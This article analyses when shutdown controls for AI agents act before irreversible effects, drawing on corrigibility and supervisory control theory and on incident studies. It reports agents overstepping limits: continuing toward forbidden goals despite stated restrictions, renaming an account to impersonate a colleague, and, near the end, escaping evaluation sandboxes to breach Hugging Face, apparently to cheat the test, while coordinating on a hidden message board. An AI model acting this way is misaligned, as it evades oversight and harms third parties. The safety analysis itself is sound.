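# Stopping AI systems in time: when a shutdown control can prevent irreversible effects

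## What does it mean for a stop control to act in time?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model produces text, and a surrounding program treats some of it as instructions and carries them out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model from this program, which it calls the harness, and from the environment, where the actions take effect. Most actions are tool calls. The model names an operation and fills in its details, such as an invoice number, an amount and a bank account, and the harness passes the request to the service that performs it.

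An effect is a change in the world outside the AI system, such as a sent e-mail, a captured payment, or a deleted record. Every effect has a commit point, the moment after which the system that started it can no longer withdraw it by itself. An e-mail in a drafts folder has changed nothing yet, but once the mail server has passed it on, the program that wrote it cannot recall it. People can sometimes compensate for an effect later, with a refund or a restored backup, but that is a new action, and the original effect still happened.

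A stop control is any means by which a person can halt an agent, whether a button, a command that ends the process or the removal of the agent's passwords. People install such controls to prevent effects, so the way to judge whether one worked is to look at the commit point. A process can be halted after the agent has already emptied a bank account. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of twelve ways in which dealings between people and agents go wrong, includes among its questions for designers how long a user has before an action takes effect, which few people who install a stop button could answer offhand.

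### The window and the latency

Whether a stop prevents an effect depends on two lengths of time, both measured from the first detectable sign of trouble. The intervention window, W, runs from that sign to the commit point. The stop latency, L, runs from that sign to the moment after which no covered effect can commit. An effect is covered if the operator has named it as one the stop must prevent. The stop succeeds when L is shorter than W.

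In an invented example, an agent that pays a company's invoices picks up one whose bank account differs from the account on file for that supplier. The mismatch is the first detectable sign. The payment gateway, the service that passes payment orders to the bank, will capture the money 20 seconds later, so W is 20 seconds. Monitoring software takes 5 seconds to raise an alert, and the person on duty takes 12 seconds to read it, decide and press stop. The command takes 2 seconds to reach the worker (the process running the agent), which needs 4 seconds to halt. L is therefore 5 + 12 + 2 + 4 = 23 seconds. The stop control works as designed and the screen shows "stopped", but the worker halts 3 seconds after the money has left.

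Now suppose the same button sends its command to the gateway, which refuses the payment on receipt. L no longer includes the 4 seconds for halting the worker, so it is 19 seconds, and the payment does not happen, although the worker is still running.

| Seconds after the first sign | Button halts the worker | Button blocks the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appears | 5 | 5 |
| Person presses stop | 17 | 17 |
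| Command arrives | 19 | 19 |
| No payment can commit any more (L) | 23 | 19 |
| Gateway captures the payment unless blocked (W) | 20 | 20 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the control in the middle column halts an agent within 6 seconds of the press. That figure is little help in judging whether the control stops the payment in time, because it leaves out the 17 seconds that pass before the press.

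The starting point matters for a similar reason. If latency were measured from the alert, a slower alarm would use up more of the window without changing the reported latency. Latency should instead be measured from the first *detectable* sign, so that it includes the alarm's delay. This also requires the operator to specify which signal counts. If the operator could have noticed something odd in the invoice e-mail a minute before the mismatch, the window is a minute longer in principle, but the operator can use that minute only if a person or system is watching for the earlier signal.

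If no sign precedes the commit point, W is zero and a stop that waits for a sign cannot help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, control of reversible harm depends on whether the control loop is fast enough, and the expected delay is infinite if nobody can observe the violation. The paper concludes that runtime control cannot help at all with irreversible harm. The payment case does not support so broad a conclusion, since a captured payment may be just as final but 20 seconds of warning came before it. The difference seems to arise because the paper models irreversible harm as a sudden jump.

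### The controllability contract

Neither W nor L is a constant. People read alerts at different speeds, networks slow down, and one payment commits faster than the next. An operator who wants to rely on a stop control has to promise something about it in advance. The declared deadline, D, is the longest stop latency that the operator promises for a named class of effects. A controllability contract is a testable promise that, for named effects and conditions,

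L ≤ D < W

with a stated probability. D is a number that somebody writes down beforehand, whereas L and W come from measurement.

The contract can break in two ways. The first is that the stop is slower than declared. For example, the operator promises 19 seconds, but the person on duty takes 15 seconds instead of 12, so L is 22 seconds even with the gateway block. Regular drills will catch this, since anyone can measure the overrun with a stopwatch.

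In the other case, the declared deadline is longer than the window. The operator promises to stop within 25 seconds and the stop takes 23, so every drill passes, but the payment leaves at 20. Timing the stop more carefully will never expose the fault, because the operator is wrong about the gateway. The only fix is to measure how quickly payments actually commit. This seems the worse of the two failures, because each successful drill adds confidence in a deadline that is too late to stop the payment.

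An operator who promises to stop a system within 15 seconds but takes 19 has broken the contract, even if no payment is lost. Evaluations should count broken contracts and lost payments separately.

The stated probability matters because the person's response time varies. Suppose that 12 seconds is only the average, and that the actual time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8 and 16 seconds. With the gateway block, L is then 7 seconds plus the person's time. A declared deadline of 19 seconds, which looked safe on the average figures, is met only half the time. The stop prevents the payment if the person takes less than 13 seconds, which happens five times in eight. With the button that halts the worker, the stop prevents the payment only one time in eight. To meet the deadline every time, the operator would have to declare 23 seconds, which is longer than the window. The operator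 therefore can't declare a deadline that is both always met and short enough to prevent the payment. The operator can make the gateway hold payments for longer, let software block them without waiting for a person, or declare a failure rate of three in eight.

When the window W varies too, the chance of a breach is at most the chance that the stopping time L exceeds the deadline D plus the chance that W is no longer than D. If 1 stop in 100 misses the deadline and 2 payments in 100 commit by then, a breach occurs in at most 3 cases in 100.

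The phrase "controllability contract" has no standard definition, and the idea draws on several sources. The closest is *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of software frameworks for building agents. It sets out four clauses, one for each stop function that these frameworks provide: approval, rejection, resumption, and cancellation or timeout. Under the cancellation clause, no further effect of the run may occur after the caller has observed the stop. The endpoint of L likewise depends on what reaches the outside world, not on whether a process has ended. But the clause specifies only the order of events, not how long a stop may take. A framework that took a minute to confirm a stop could satisfy it even if a dozen payments were captured during that minute.

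*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) uses a similar declared limit on the response for collectives of agents. A supervisor chooses among authorized interventions within a declared "response budget", and the paper measures each intervention by the worst-case probability of a specified prohibited effect over a fixed period. On this account, control requires at least one adequate intervention to be available, but that is not sufficient because the supervisor must still select and execute it within the timing limits, as the payment example also shows.

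Other work uses the word "contract" differently. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a formal agreement that limits what an agent may consume and how long it may operate. An agent with a ten-minute limit can still make a bad payment in its first minute, so a cap on L is still needed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) addresses delay on the agent's side. A call that looked acceptable in one state of the system may go out several control steps later, so the paper proposes that the call must be admissible in every state the system might be in when the call is invoked.

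### Acceptance, authority and timeliness

People arguing about off switches often conflate three questions: whether the system accepts a stop, whether anyone has the authority to order one, and whether the stop arrives in time. The invoice agent accepted its stop, and the person on duty had the authority to order it, but it came too late to prevent the payment.

Acceptance matters most for an in-band stop, meaning a stop sent as a message that the model reads and must choose to obey. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, measured something close to acceptance. They gave agents built on the open-source system OpenClaw and the model GPT-5.2 900 high-risk tasks with explicit safety or control conditions, and counted how often the agents carried on towards the forbidden goal. Agents did so in 63 percent of cases, and in 58 and 59 percent with two kinds of added safeguard. They frequently acknowledged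 the restriction and continued, as if it were a conversational preference. The count includes cases where the agent merely gave usable advice against a stated rule, so it doesn't separate refusing a task from halting one, and newer models may do better or worse. The test also didn't measure timing. Li and colleagues list interruptibility, separately from authority, among their requirements for a controllable system, and describe it as ensuring that unsafe trajectories can be "stopped in time", but they don't give a figure for "in time".

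A refusal at the payment gateway works whether or not the model accepts it, which is a large part of its appeal. But an agent that is still running may look for another way to pay, so a contract has to name the effects it covers, and the operator has to check that every route to those effects goes through the block.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines the authority to stop AI systems and argues that stopping is as much an institutional practice as a technical one. It analyses stopping along four dimensions: what people can technically interrupt, who may stop what, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Authority became the contested point in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The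 dispute was over the government's grounds for the order, not Anthropic's ability to switch the models off. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

None of his four dimensions is a length of time, although he observes that existing rules rarely settle who is accountable if no one acts in time. One of his cases shows why time should be treated separately. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. An escalator does not resist being stopped, and everyone present was allowed to press the button, but almost all of L passed before anyone did.

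With agents, the same gap can be harder to see. Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button does not prove that control is effective, and that a request for approval may reach a person after the meaningful decision has been made. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related argument about whole societies: control can become difficult while shutdown remains possible, and people then need to understand clearly which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. In the terms used here, they need to know W for each consequence they care about.

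### What the theory of shutdown settles

Researchers have studied acceptance for more than a decade under the name of corrigibility, the property of a system that cooperates with correction and shutdown. The theory is precise about acceptance but mostly leaves out timeliness.

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt define an agent as shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. Obedience means the agent shuts down when the human requests it. Vigilance means the human requests shutdown whenever the expected value of letting the agent proceed is negative. The agent is partly responsible for ensuring this, for example by not manipulating the human. Caution means, roughly, that shutting down is never itself harmful. Together, these conditions guarantee that the human benefits on balance.

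One formal definition of obedience is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H is the human's instruction, S is the agent's state, and 0 means shutdown for both. The "do" means that someone sets the instruction to shutdown, and the agent must then shut down with probability 1. The formula has no variable for time, so a worker that halts 4 seconds after each command satisfies it, and so would one that halted after 4 hours.

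The mathematics allows a defender of the definition to read S = 0 as "shut down before the commit point", but this reading assumes that the shutdown happens in time. The defender would still have to show that the assumption holds for a given gateway and a given person on duty.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave, and mentions that these could be defined as states in which the agent has shut down within 5 minutes of deployment. One of its theorems concerns agents that act almost optimally for a known goal. If all such agents reach a safe state in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, agents slightly closer to optimal do so in fewer than N + 1, provided that they do not "play dead" by entering a state that only resembles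 shutdown. This limits the average stopping time, but it does not guarantee that a stop control acts in time, because the limit applies only to the average and counts steps from the start of the run rather than time from a sign of trouble. The paper also acknowledges that its definition permits an agent to resist shutdown temporarily as long as it shuts down later.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the most detailed treatment. It starts from five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop humans from pressing the shutdown button, does not seek to press it itself, builds only sub-agents that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task. In Nayebi's single-round game, the assistant can disable the switch and act, propose an action and wait for the human, or turn itself off. Its goals are weighted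 in strict order, from highest to lowest: deference to the human, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, low impact, and the task. Waiting scores +1 on deference, and either of the other moves scores −1. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy is to wait whenever waiting is available.

In that game, the human never has to race the clock, because the action goes ahead only after they reply. The commit point therefore cannot come before the decision, and W lasts as long as the human needs. In the invoice example, the agent would show the payment to the person on duty and hold it until they replied, whether that took 12 seconds or 12 hours. This solves the timing problem but slows the agent down, and it works only for actions that can wait. It does not cover an action already on its way to the gateway when the problem appears.

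The many-round version of the game measures time in rounds, each with one move and, if the assistant waits, one human reply. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure, which he defines as the assistant lying, incurring the penalty for impact, or acting or switching itself off without waiting. A late human reply does not count as failure. Two details resemble a deadline. One measure of impact uses the chance of reaching shutdown within k steps, where the designer picks k, but a step has no length in seconds. The other is a "control meter" that runs from 0 to 1 and tends to rise as the agent takes risky actions. A designer can choose to multiply the value of shutdown by one minus the meter, so that a later shutdown is worth less, but this penalty tracks accumulated risk rather than elapsed time. Nayebi adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

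Practical guidance shares the theory's strengths and its omission. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. The eighth is interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. Under the report's guidance on this principle, developers should build shutdown outside the model's own reasoning, and whoever controls the execution environment is responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reverting its effects. These requirements are demanding on acceptance, and they partly assign authority.

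The principle allows a person to intervene "at any point" but doesn't specify how soon the intervention must take effect. Deployers should set their own thresholds for intervening, in proportion to the severity of the anomaly, but they don't have to state how long a stop takes or compare that with the time available before an effect becomes irreversible. A company could follow this guidance and build the invoice agent's stop button outside the model, where the model can't interfere with it, and the payment could still go out at 20 seconds, before the worker halts at 23.

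## When can an effect no longer be stopped?

An effect is irreversible if nobody can undo it within a stated time and at a stated cost. These limits depend on how long people can wait and how much they are prepared to pay. If restoring a deleted database from a backup takes six hours, the deletion is reversible for a shop that can wait until tomorrow but irreversible for a hospital that needs the records within the hour.

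In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes insuring AI agents one action at a time, and therefore has to specify which actions need a price. An action is "side-effect-bearing" if, compared with doing nothing, it changes a part of the outside world named in the insurance contract, and if the agent alone cannot freely and immediately reverse the change within the contract's limits on time and cost. Sending an e-mail, writing to a database and making a payment qualify, but the model's internal reasoning does not.

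A mistaken payment still counts even if the recipient sends it back the same afternoon, because the agent alone could not reverse it and depended on the recipient's goodwill. Chen's list of actions with side effects also includes refunds. A refund has its own commit point and can go to the wrong account, just as the original payment did.

To identify losses that cannot be recovered, Chen compares an action with a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same purpose. The default for sending an e-mail is saving a draft, and the default for a trade is a practice trade on paper. The contract fixes these pairs in advance so the operator cannot pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Suppose a trade, in bad cases, leaves the company $10,000 worse off than the practice trade would. If the best permitted follow-up recovers only $7,000, Chen counts the exposure as irreversible because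 the remaining $3,000 cannot be recovered. The exposure would not count if a permitted follow-up could recover the full $10,000.

This works well for trades but less well for a leaked medical record. Because the method expresses every harm as a single quantity of loss, a large enough payment would count as compensation for the leak even though strangers still have the record.

### What compensation can restore

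The table compares common actions. Details vary between services, so an operator has to check each commit point on the actual system.

| Action | Usual commit point | What a later action can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an e-mail | The sender's server passes the message on | A correction can change what the reader believes | The reader has seen the message |
| Paying by card | The seller collects the money that the bank had set aside | A refund returns the amount | The use of the money in the meantime, and all of it if no one will refund |
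| Deleting data with a backup | The system destroys the live copy | The data as they stood at the last backup | Later changes, and service during the repair |
| Deleting data without a backup | The system destroys the last recoverable copy | Whatever people can rebuild from other records | The rest |
| Publishing data | The first outsider takes a copy | Taking the page down stops new readers | Control over copies already made |
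| Moving a vehicle or machine | The last moment at which braking still avoids contact | Repairs and payment for damage | Health or life, if someone is hurt |

The "undo" button in some mail programs is consistent with the first row, because the program holds the message for a few seconds before sending it and the button prevents it from being sent. With a card payment, the buyer may lose the power to cancel before the money moves, since the seller is normally the one who can release the amount set aside. The commit point for the buyer's agent then comes earlier than the one for the payment as a whole.

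How much compensation helps also depends on the effect. A company that publishes a password by mistake can change it, which makes the copies useless, but it can't change its customers' home addresses if it publishes those.

Physical movement is the easiest case to calculate. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If a person stands in its path, the commit point is 10 metres before that person, or one second before the vehicle would reach them without braking. At 20 metres per second, the braking distance is 40 metres and the commit point is two seconds before contact. A decision to speed up therefore shortens the intervention window, even if it is made long before anyone is in sight.

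Restoring a software agent to an earlier saved state brings back its memory and plans but does not undo its effects on other systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some files. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account name back, though an administrator could do so in moments if someone noticed.

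Restoring an agent can even add effects. Wang and colleagues point out that the agent may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Conventional systems guard against repeats by attaching an identifying key to each request, but a language model writes the request again, and the new version may not match the old key.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate them, and judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of the runs were question-answering tasks, so the figures describe failed tasks rather than lasting harm. Still, they suggest that restoring a saved state is a weak substitute for stopping the agent before it acts.

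### When the last chance comes before the harm

An operator who watches for the harmful action may miss the last chance to stop it. For example, an agent might prepare a report and hand it at 9 p.m. to an outside publishing service that will publish it at midnight and accepts no cancellations. If someone notices at 10 p.m. that the report contains customers' home addresses, the harm is still two hours away, but the commit point passed at 9 p.m., so W is zero.

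An earlier step can also make a later action irreversible that would otherwise be reversible. Suppose an agent deletes old backups at 10:00 to free disk space and deletes the live database at 10:05. A reviewer might well approve the first deletion, because nobody is using the backups. Once the backups are gone, though, nobody can undo the second deletion. Stopping the agent at 10:03 saves the database, but the company can no longer use those backups to recover from a later error.

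The error behind a failure often appears well before the failure. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67 percent of the run. In 37 of the 88 human-labeled runs, the fault came before the step that people had marked as decisive, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. An early fault is not yet a point of no return, because later steps could still correct it. But given these gaps, an operator has reason to look some way before the damage for the last chance to prevent it.

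One can define that last chance precisely. Let N be the set of states of the agent and its surroundings from which no available intervention is certain to prevent the effect. Whatever the operator does from a state in N, events beyond the operator's control could still produce the effect. The point of no return is the step at which the agent and its surroundings enter N.

To find N in a simple system, we start with the states in which the effect has already happened. We then add every state from which an event that the operator cannot block leads into the set, and repeat this until there is nothing left to add. In the publishing example, we add "report published" first and "report handed over" second. "Report prepared" stays out of N because the operator can still refuse the handover.

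N depends on both the agent and the available interventions. If the publishing service agreed to honour cancellations until 11 p.m., the hours between 9 and 11 would drop out of N and the operator would have time to act. An informal telephone call to the service's staff might also work, but it would depend on their cooperation.

### The controllability condition

The mathematics for this reasoning comes from supervisory control theory, which deals with systems that change through separate events, such as a part arriving at a machine. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey of their own theory, divides these events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A controller, which they call a supervisor, can disable controllable events at any time but has no influence over uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet.

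Now suppose an engineer specifies K, the set of event sequences that the system should be allowed to produce. A controller can confine the system to K and its beginnings only if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ M ⊆ K̄

Here K̄ contains the sequences in K and all their beginnings, Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, and M contains every physically possible sequence (Ramadge and Wonham call this set L). Whenever an uncontrollable event can physically follow a permitted beginning, the resulting sequence must also be permitted. Otherwise the system can leave the permitted set through an event that nobody can block.

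In the publishing example, the possible events are *prepare*, *hand over* and *publish*, in that order, and the engineer wants to allow every sequence that does not contain *publish*. The sequence *prepare, hand over* qualifies, but *publish* can follow it and is uncontrollable, so the condition fails. The engineer has to disallow *hand over* as well, which leaves only *prepare* and meets the condition.

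Ramadge and Wonham prove that any specification contains a unique largest controllable part to fall back on, which rules out the unwanted behaviour while forbidding as little else as possible. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* already reduces the question of whether a suitable controller exists to finding this part. If it is empty, no controller can do the job. For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm finds the part in at most m × n rounds, where m and n are the numbers of states in the models of the system and the specification.

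Their best-known example puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The controller must keep the animals from ever meeting, and it can close every door except one cat door between rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, the cat can walk through the open door at any moment. That position already belongs to N, so the controller has to act earlier, on a door that it can close. Their solution is stricter, because both animals must always be able to return to their starting rooms. Once either animal leaves its starting room, the controller keeps the other shut in its own.

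### Adding a clock

The condition above covers only the order of events, not how long they take. From it we can tell that publication follows the handover, but not whether a three-hour wait leaves time to cancel. Brandin and Wonham (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, extended the theory by treating each tick of a clock as an event.

*Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013) describes the timed model, in which each event has a lower and an upper time bound. The lower bound typically represents a delay in communication or in enforcing a control, and the upper bound a hard deadline. An event with a finite upper bound must occur by that deadline unless something else intervenes. An event without one may never occur. The controller can forbid an event indefinitely only if the event has no finite upper bound.

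No controller can stop the clock indefinitely, but some events are "forcible": the controller can rely on them to happen before the next tick. The controllability condition therefore gains a second part. As before, the permitted behaviour must include every uncontrollable event that can happen at a given point. It must now also include the next tick, unless a forcible event can happen first.

In symbols, write Elig(K, s) for the events that the specification permits after a sequence s, and Elig(G, s) for those that can physically occur in the system G. Then K is controllable if, for every permitted s,

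Elig(K, s) ⊇ Elig(G, s) ∩ (Σᵤ ∪ {tick}) when Elig(K, s) contains no forcible event,

Elig(K, s) ⊇ Elig(G, s) ∩ Σᵤ when it contains one.

Suppose an action commits exactly 3 ticks after launch, and a stop needs 4 ticks to take effect. Even if the stop command is sent at the moment of launch, the stop still has one tick to go when the action has to commit. The commit is uncontrollable at that point, so any specification that permits a launch followed by 3 ticks must also permit the harm.

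The specification cannot forbid the third tick, because after 2 ticks no forcible event is ready to preempt it. The same is true of the next tick after 1 tick and immediately after launch. The controller can only forbid the launch itself. Every state after launch is therefore in N, including the first, when the action has had no effect yet and the stop command is already in transit.

| Ticks the stop needs | What happens | Can the controller guarantee prevention? |
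|---|---|---|
| 2 | The stop is ready after tick 2 and gets in before tick 3 | Yes |
| 3 | After tick 3 the stop and the commit are both possible | No |
| 4 | After tick 3 only the commit is possible | No |

A stop has to be faster than the commit because, when both are possible at the same moment (the middle row), the controller cannot count on the stop happening first. A later extension, *Supervisory Control Theory With Event Forcing*, lets the controller force certain events that pre-empt uncontrollable ones. In such a model, a tie could count as a success, but the engineer would first have to show that the real stop does pre-empt the commit.

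The case above assumed that the sign of trouble came at launch. If it came one tick later, only 2 ticks would remain before the commit, so a 2-tick stop would also fail.

The theory may also be stricter than an operator wants. Suppose the action commits anywhere between 3 and 6 ticks after launch. A stop that takes 4 ticks would often succeed, but the theory still treats the launch as the last controllable point, because the commit could come at 3 and the theory doesn't account for probabilities. A controllability contract with a stated probability can allow the 4-tick stop, as long as the operator has measured how often commits come early and is willing to accept the resulting losses.

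### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers found a similar limit when studying monitors, programs that check each action just before it happens and end the run if the action would break a rule. Earlier work by Fred Schneider treated every action as one the monitor could prevent. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

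A monitor can enforce some timing rules but not others. If a rule forbids logins for at least 3 time units after a failure, the monitor can count ticks and refuse logins until enough have passed. It cannot enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within 3 time units as long as it keeps running. When 3 ticks have passed without an answer, the system has not yet broken the rule, but the fourth tick breaks it. The monitor cannot stop that tick, so it can only record the violation.

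The monitor could shut the system down after the third tick, but it would then also end runs in which the answer was about to arrive. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to leave compliant runs alone. People who operate stop controls can relax that requirement. An operator who halts an agent on suspicion accepts some needless stops to gain time, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the needless stops do.

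Basin and colleagues prove that, when a computer can recognise the set of possible runs, a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold. Every violation must come about through an action that the monitor can prevent. A computer must be able to decide whether a run so far could still be part of a compliant run. The rule must also hold before anything has happened. The theorem covers rules with and without deadlines.

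The wording of a stopping rule therefore affects whether a monitor of this kind can enforce it. "The agent halts within 15 seconds of the command" has the form of the answering rule, so the monitor can only detect a breach. "No message leaves unless someone approved it in the past 15 seconds" has the form of the login rule. The monitor can enforce this rule by refusing to send a message once its approval lapses, provided that every message passes through the monitor.

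The same paper gives the example of a rule that after a failure, a system must undo its actions in reverse order before continuing. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because another failure may occur during the undoing. A plan to compensate for an agent's error by reversing its actions has the same weakness, since the reversal may fail while some of the effects are still in place.

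A monitor can sometimes do more than observe an action, even if it cannot prevent it. A mail gateway, for example, might be able to delay a message but not delete it, or add a warning but not hold the message back. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, generalise the model of Basin and colleagues by arranging actions according to how much control the monitor has over each, and work out which rules the monitor can enforce.

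### Keeping an intervention available as the system changes

So far the set N has stayed fixed, but in a group of agents that learns, N can grow while every control still works. *From Emergence to Reversibility* illustrates this with a delivery company run by agents. At first every delivery needs a newly issued route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. The agents then learn to reuse old routes and repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, vehicles enter the closed region anyway, even though the restriction works as designed and no agent has exceeded its role.

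The paper therefore requires an adequate intervention to be available at every stage of growth, not only at the start. An authorised intervention J that fits the response budget counts as feasible if

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u.

Risk(J) is the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect, and ε is the highest acceptable value. Service(J) is the useful work that continues, and u is the least that the operator will accept. A path of growth preserves the ability to intervene if, at every point along it, at least one J keeps Risk(J) at or below ε and Service(J) at or above u.

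As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk limit ε is 1 percent and the service requirement u is 80 percent of normal deliveries. Withholding routes might start at a risk of 0.5 percent with 90 percent of deliveries continuing, which is feasible. Once the agents have learned to reuse routes, the risk might rise to 30 percent. The feasible set is then empty unless the company has meanwhile installed a gate that refuses to send vehicles into a closed region without a current permit. The gate might have a risk of 0.4 percent with 85 percent of deliveries continuing, which is feasible. Shutting everything down removes the risk of a forbidden delivery but also ends all service, so it fails any service requirement above zero.

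This definition differs from the one for N in its service requirement. The feasible set can be empty even when an operator could prevent the effect by total shutdown. Tracking this seems sensible, since people hesitate to use a control that stops all their work, but an operator facing a severe enough harm should still count total shutdown as available.

The paper also uses "reversible" in a special sense. The supervisor reverses the group's ability to produce an effect from now on, but the physical consequences of earlier deliveries may remain. The paper distinguishes between an intervention that works and one that the supervisor can confirm works from the records. If one agent has passed its dispatch authority to another and nobody logged the transfer, the gate may still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor has no grounds for relying on the gate.

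The paper sets out a research agenda and does not prove its central claims. It gives no conditions that guarantee an intervention will still be feasible after an update, and no theorem identifying when an operator cannot both block the harm and keep the service. It also does not explain how an operator should estimate the worst-case risk, which depends on how the agents will adapt, or how to set the length of the response budget. The paper proposes an experiment that would copy a group of agents at one moment, let the copies develop differently, and give each the same order to stop a particular effect, but it reports no results.

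## How often are AI systems stopped too late?

No one seems to have measured how often AI systems in use are stopped too late. The closest substitutes are two studies of recorded incidents, which count different things.

Perez tests his theory of stopping on about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories sorted the incidents independently, using a protocol he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, roughly 80 percent involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly the legal or institutional authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means. If that pattern is right, a new legal power to order stops would help least with agents, because someone would first have to build a control that works.

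However, two models can agree because they make the same mistake, and any finding about what was missing is a judgment about a stop that never took place. The 80 percent is also not a count of late stops, since it presumably includes cases such as a false news story, which does its harm on publication and leaves nothing to halt. The other 240 or so incidents did involve a stop, but each still caused harm, so the stop presumably came too late to prevent all of it.

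*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* comes closer to the question of timing. It counts 695 incidents, not agents, users or presses of a stop button. The researchers started with the 3,754 records in two public collections of reported AI incidents as of June 2026. They searched these for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept those in which a deployed agent had failed or done harm in its dealings with people. To test the categories, two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents. Their agreement on the twelve failure modes, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

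In 60 of the 695 incidents, people could see the failure but had no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or take over from it and did not regain control. An incident can belong to both groups, so together they cover between 60 and 102 incidents, or 9 to 15 percent. This range probably underestimates the share of incidents in which a stop came too late. In 152 incidents, some of which may also belong to these groups, nobody noticed the error until it had affected later actions or other people, so nobody could have intervened before then.

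The 42 incidents were not all cases of a broken stop button, either. In 25 of them, the person took part in every exchange with the system. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika objected to its sexual advances, but it continued making them. The 60 include an Apple Intelligence notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final took place.

Still, 54 of the 60 involved agents that worked largely on their own. Late stops made up 22 percent of the study's incidents with such agents, compared with 1 percent of those in which a person took part at each step. The researchers don't conclude from this that autonomy makes late stops many times more likely, because the collections contain only reported incidents. An agent that wipes a company's database in seconds is more likely to make the news than one that a user cancels after a minute.

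### Why the counts do not give a rate

To turn 54 late stops into a rate, we would need to know how many times agents ran, or at least how many times they needed stopping. Neither study gives either number, so the 54 could come from ten thousand runs or ten billion.

Unrecorded successes further distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators need to stop an agent 1,000 times and succeed in time on 950 occasions. If the public collections include 40 of the 50 failures but only 2 of the successes, the recorded failure rate is about 95 percent, while the true rate is 5 percent. For some kinds of system, the bias could run the other way, since a company that discovers a late stop internally may never tell anyone.

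The count of failures is incomplete even within the public collections. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed around 230 incidents. Their copy of the collections also dates from 17 June 2026, so it leaves out incidents disclosed later. For example, agents inside OpenAI had by then been using an unauthorised message board for a month, but outsiders learned of it only later that summer.

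### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. They used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face using login tokens that users had left exposed online and flaws in how its servers processed datasets. They were apparently looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation.

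METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research found during six days of work at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of what its staff noticed and when comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

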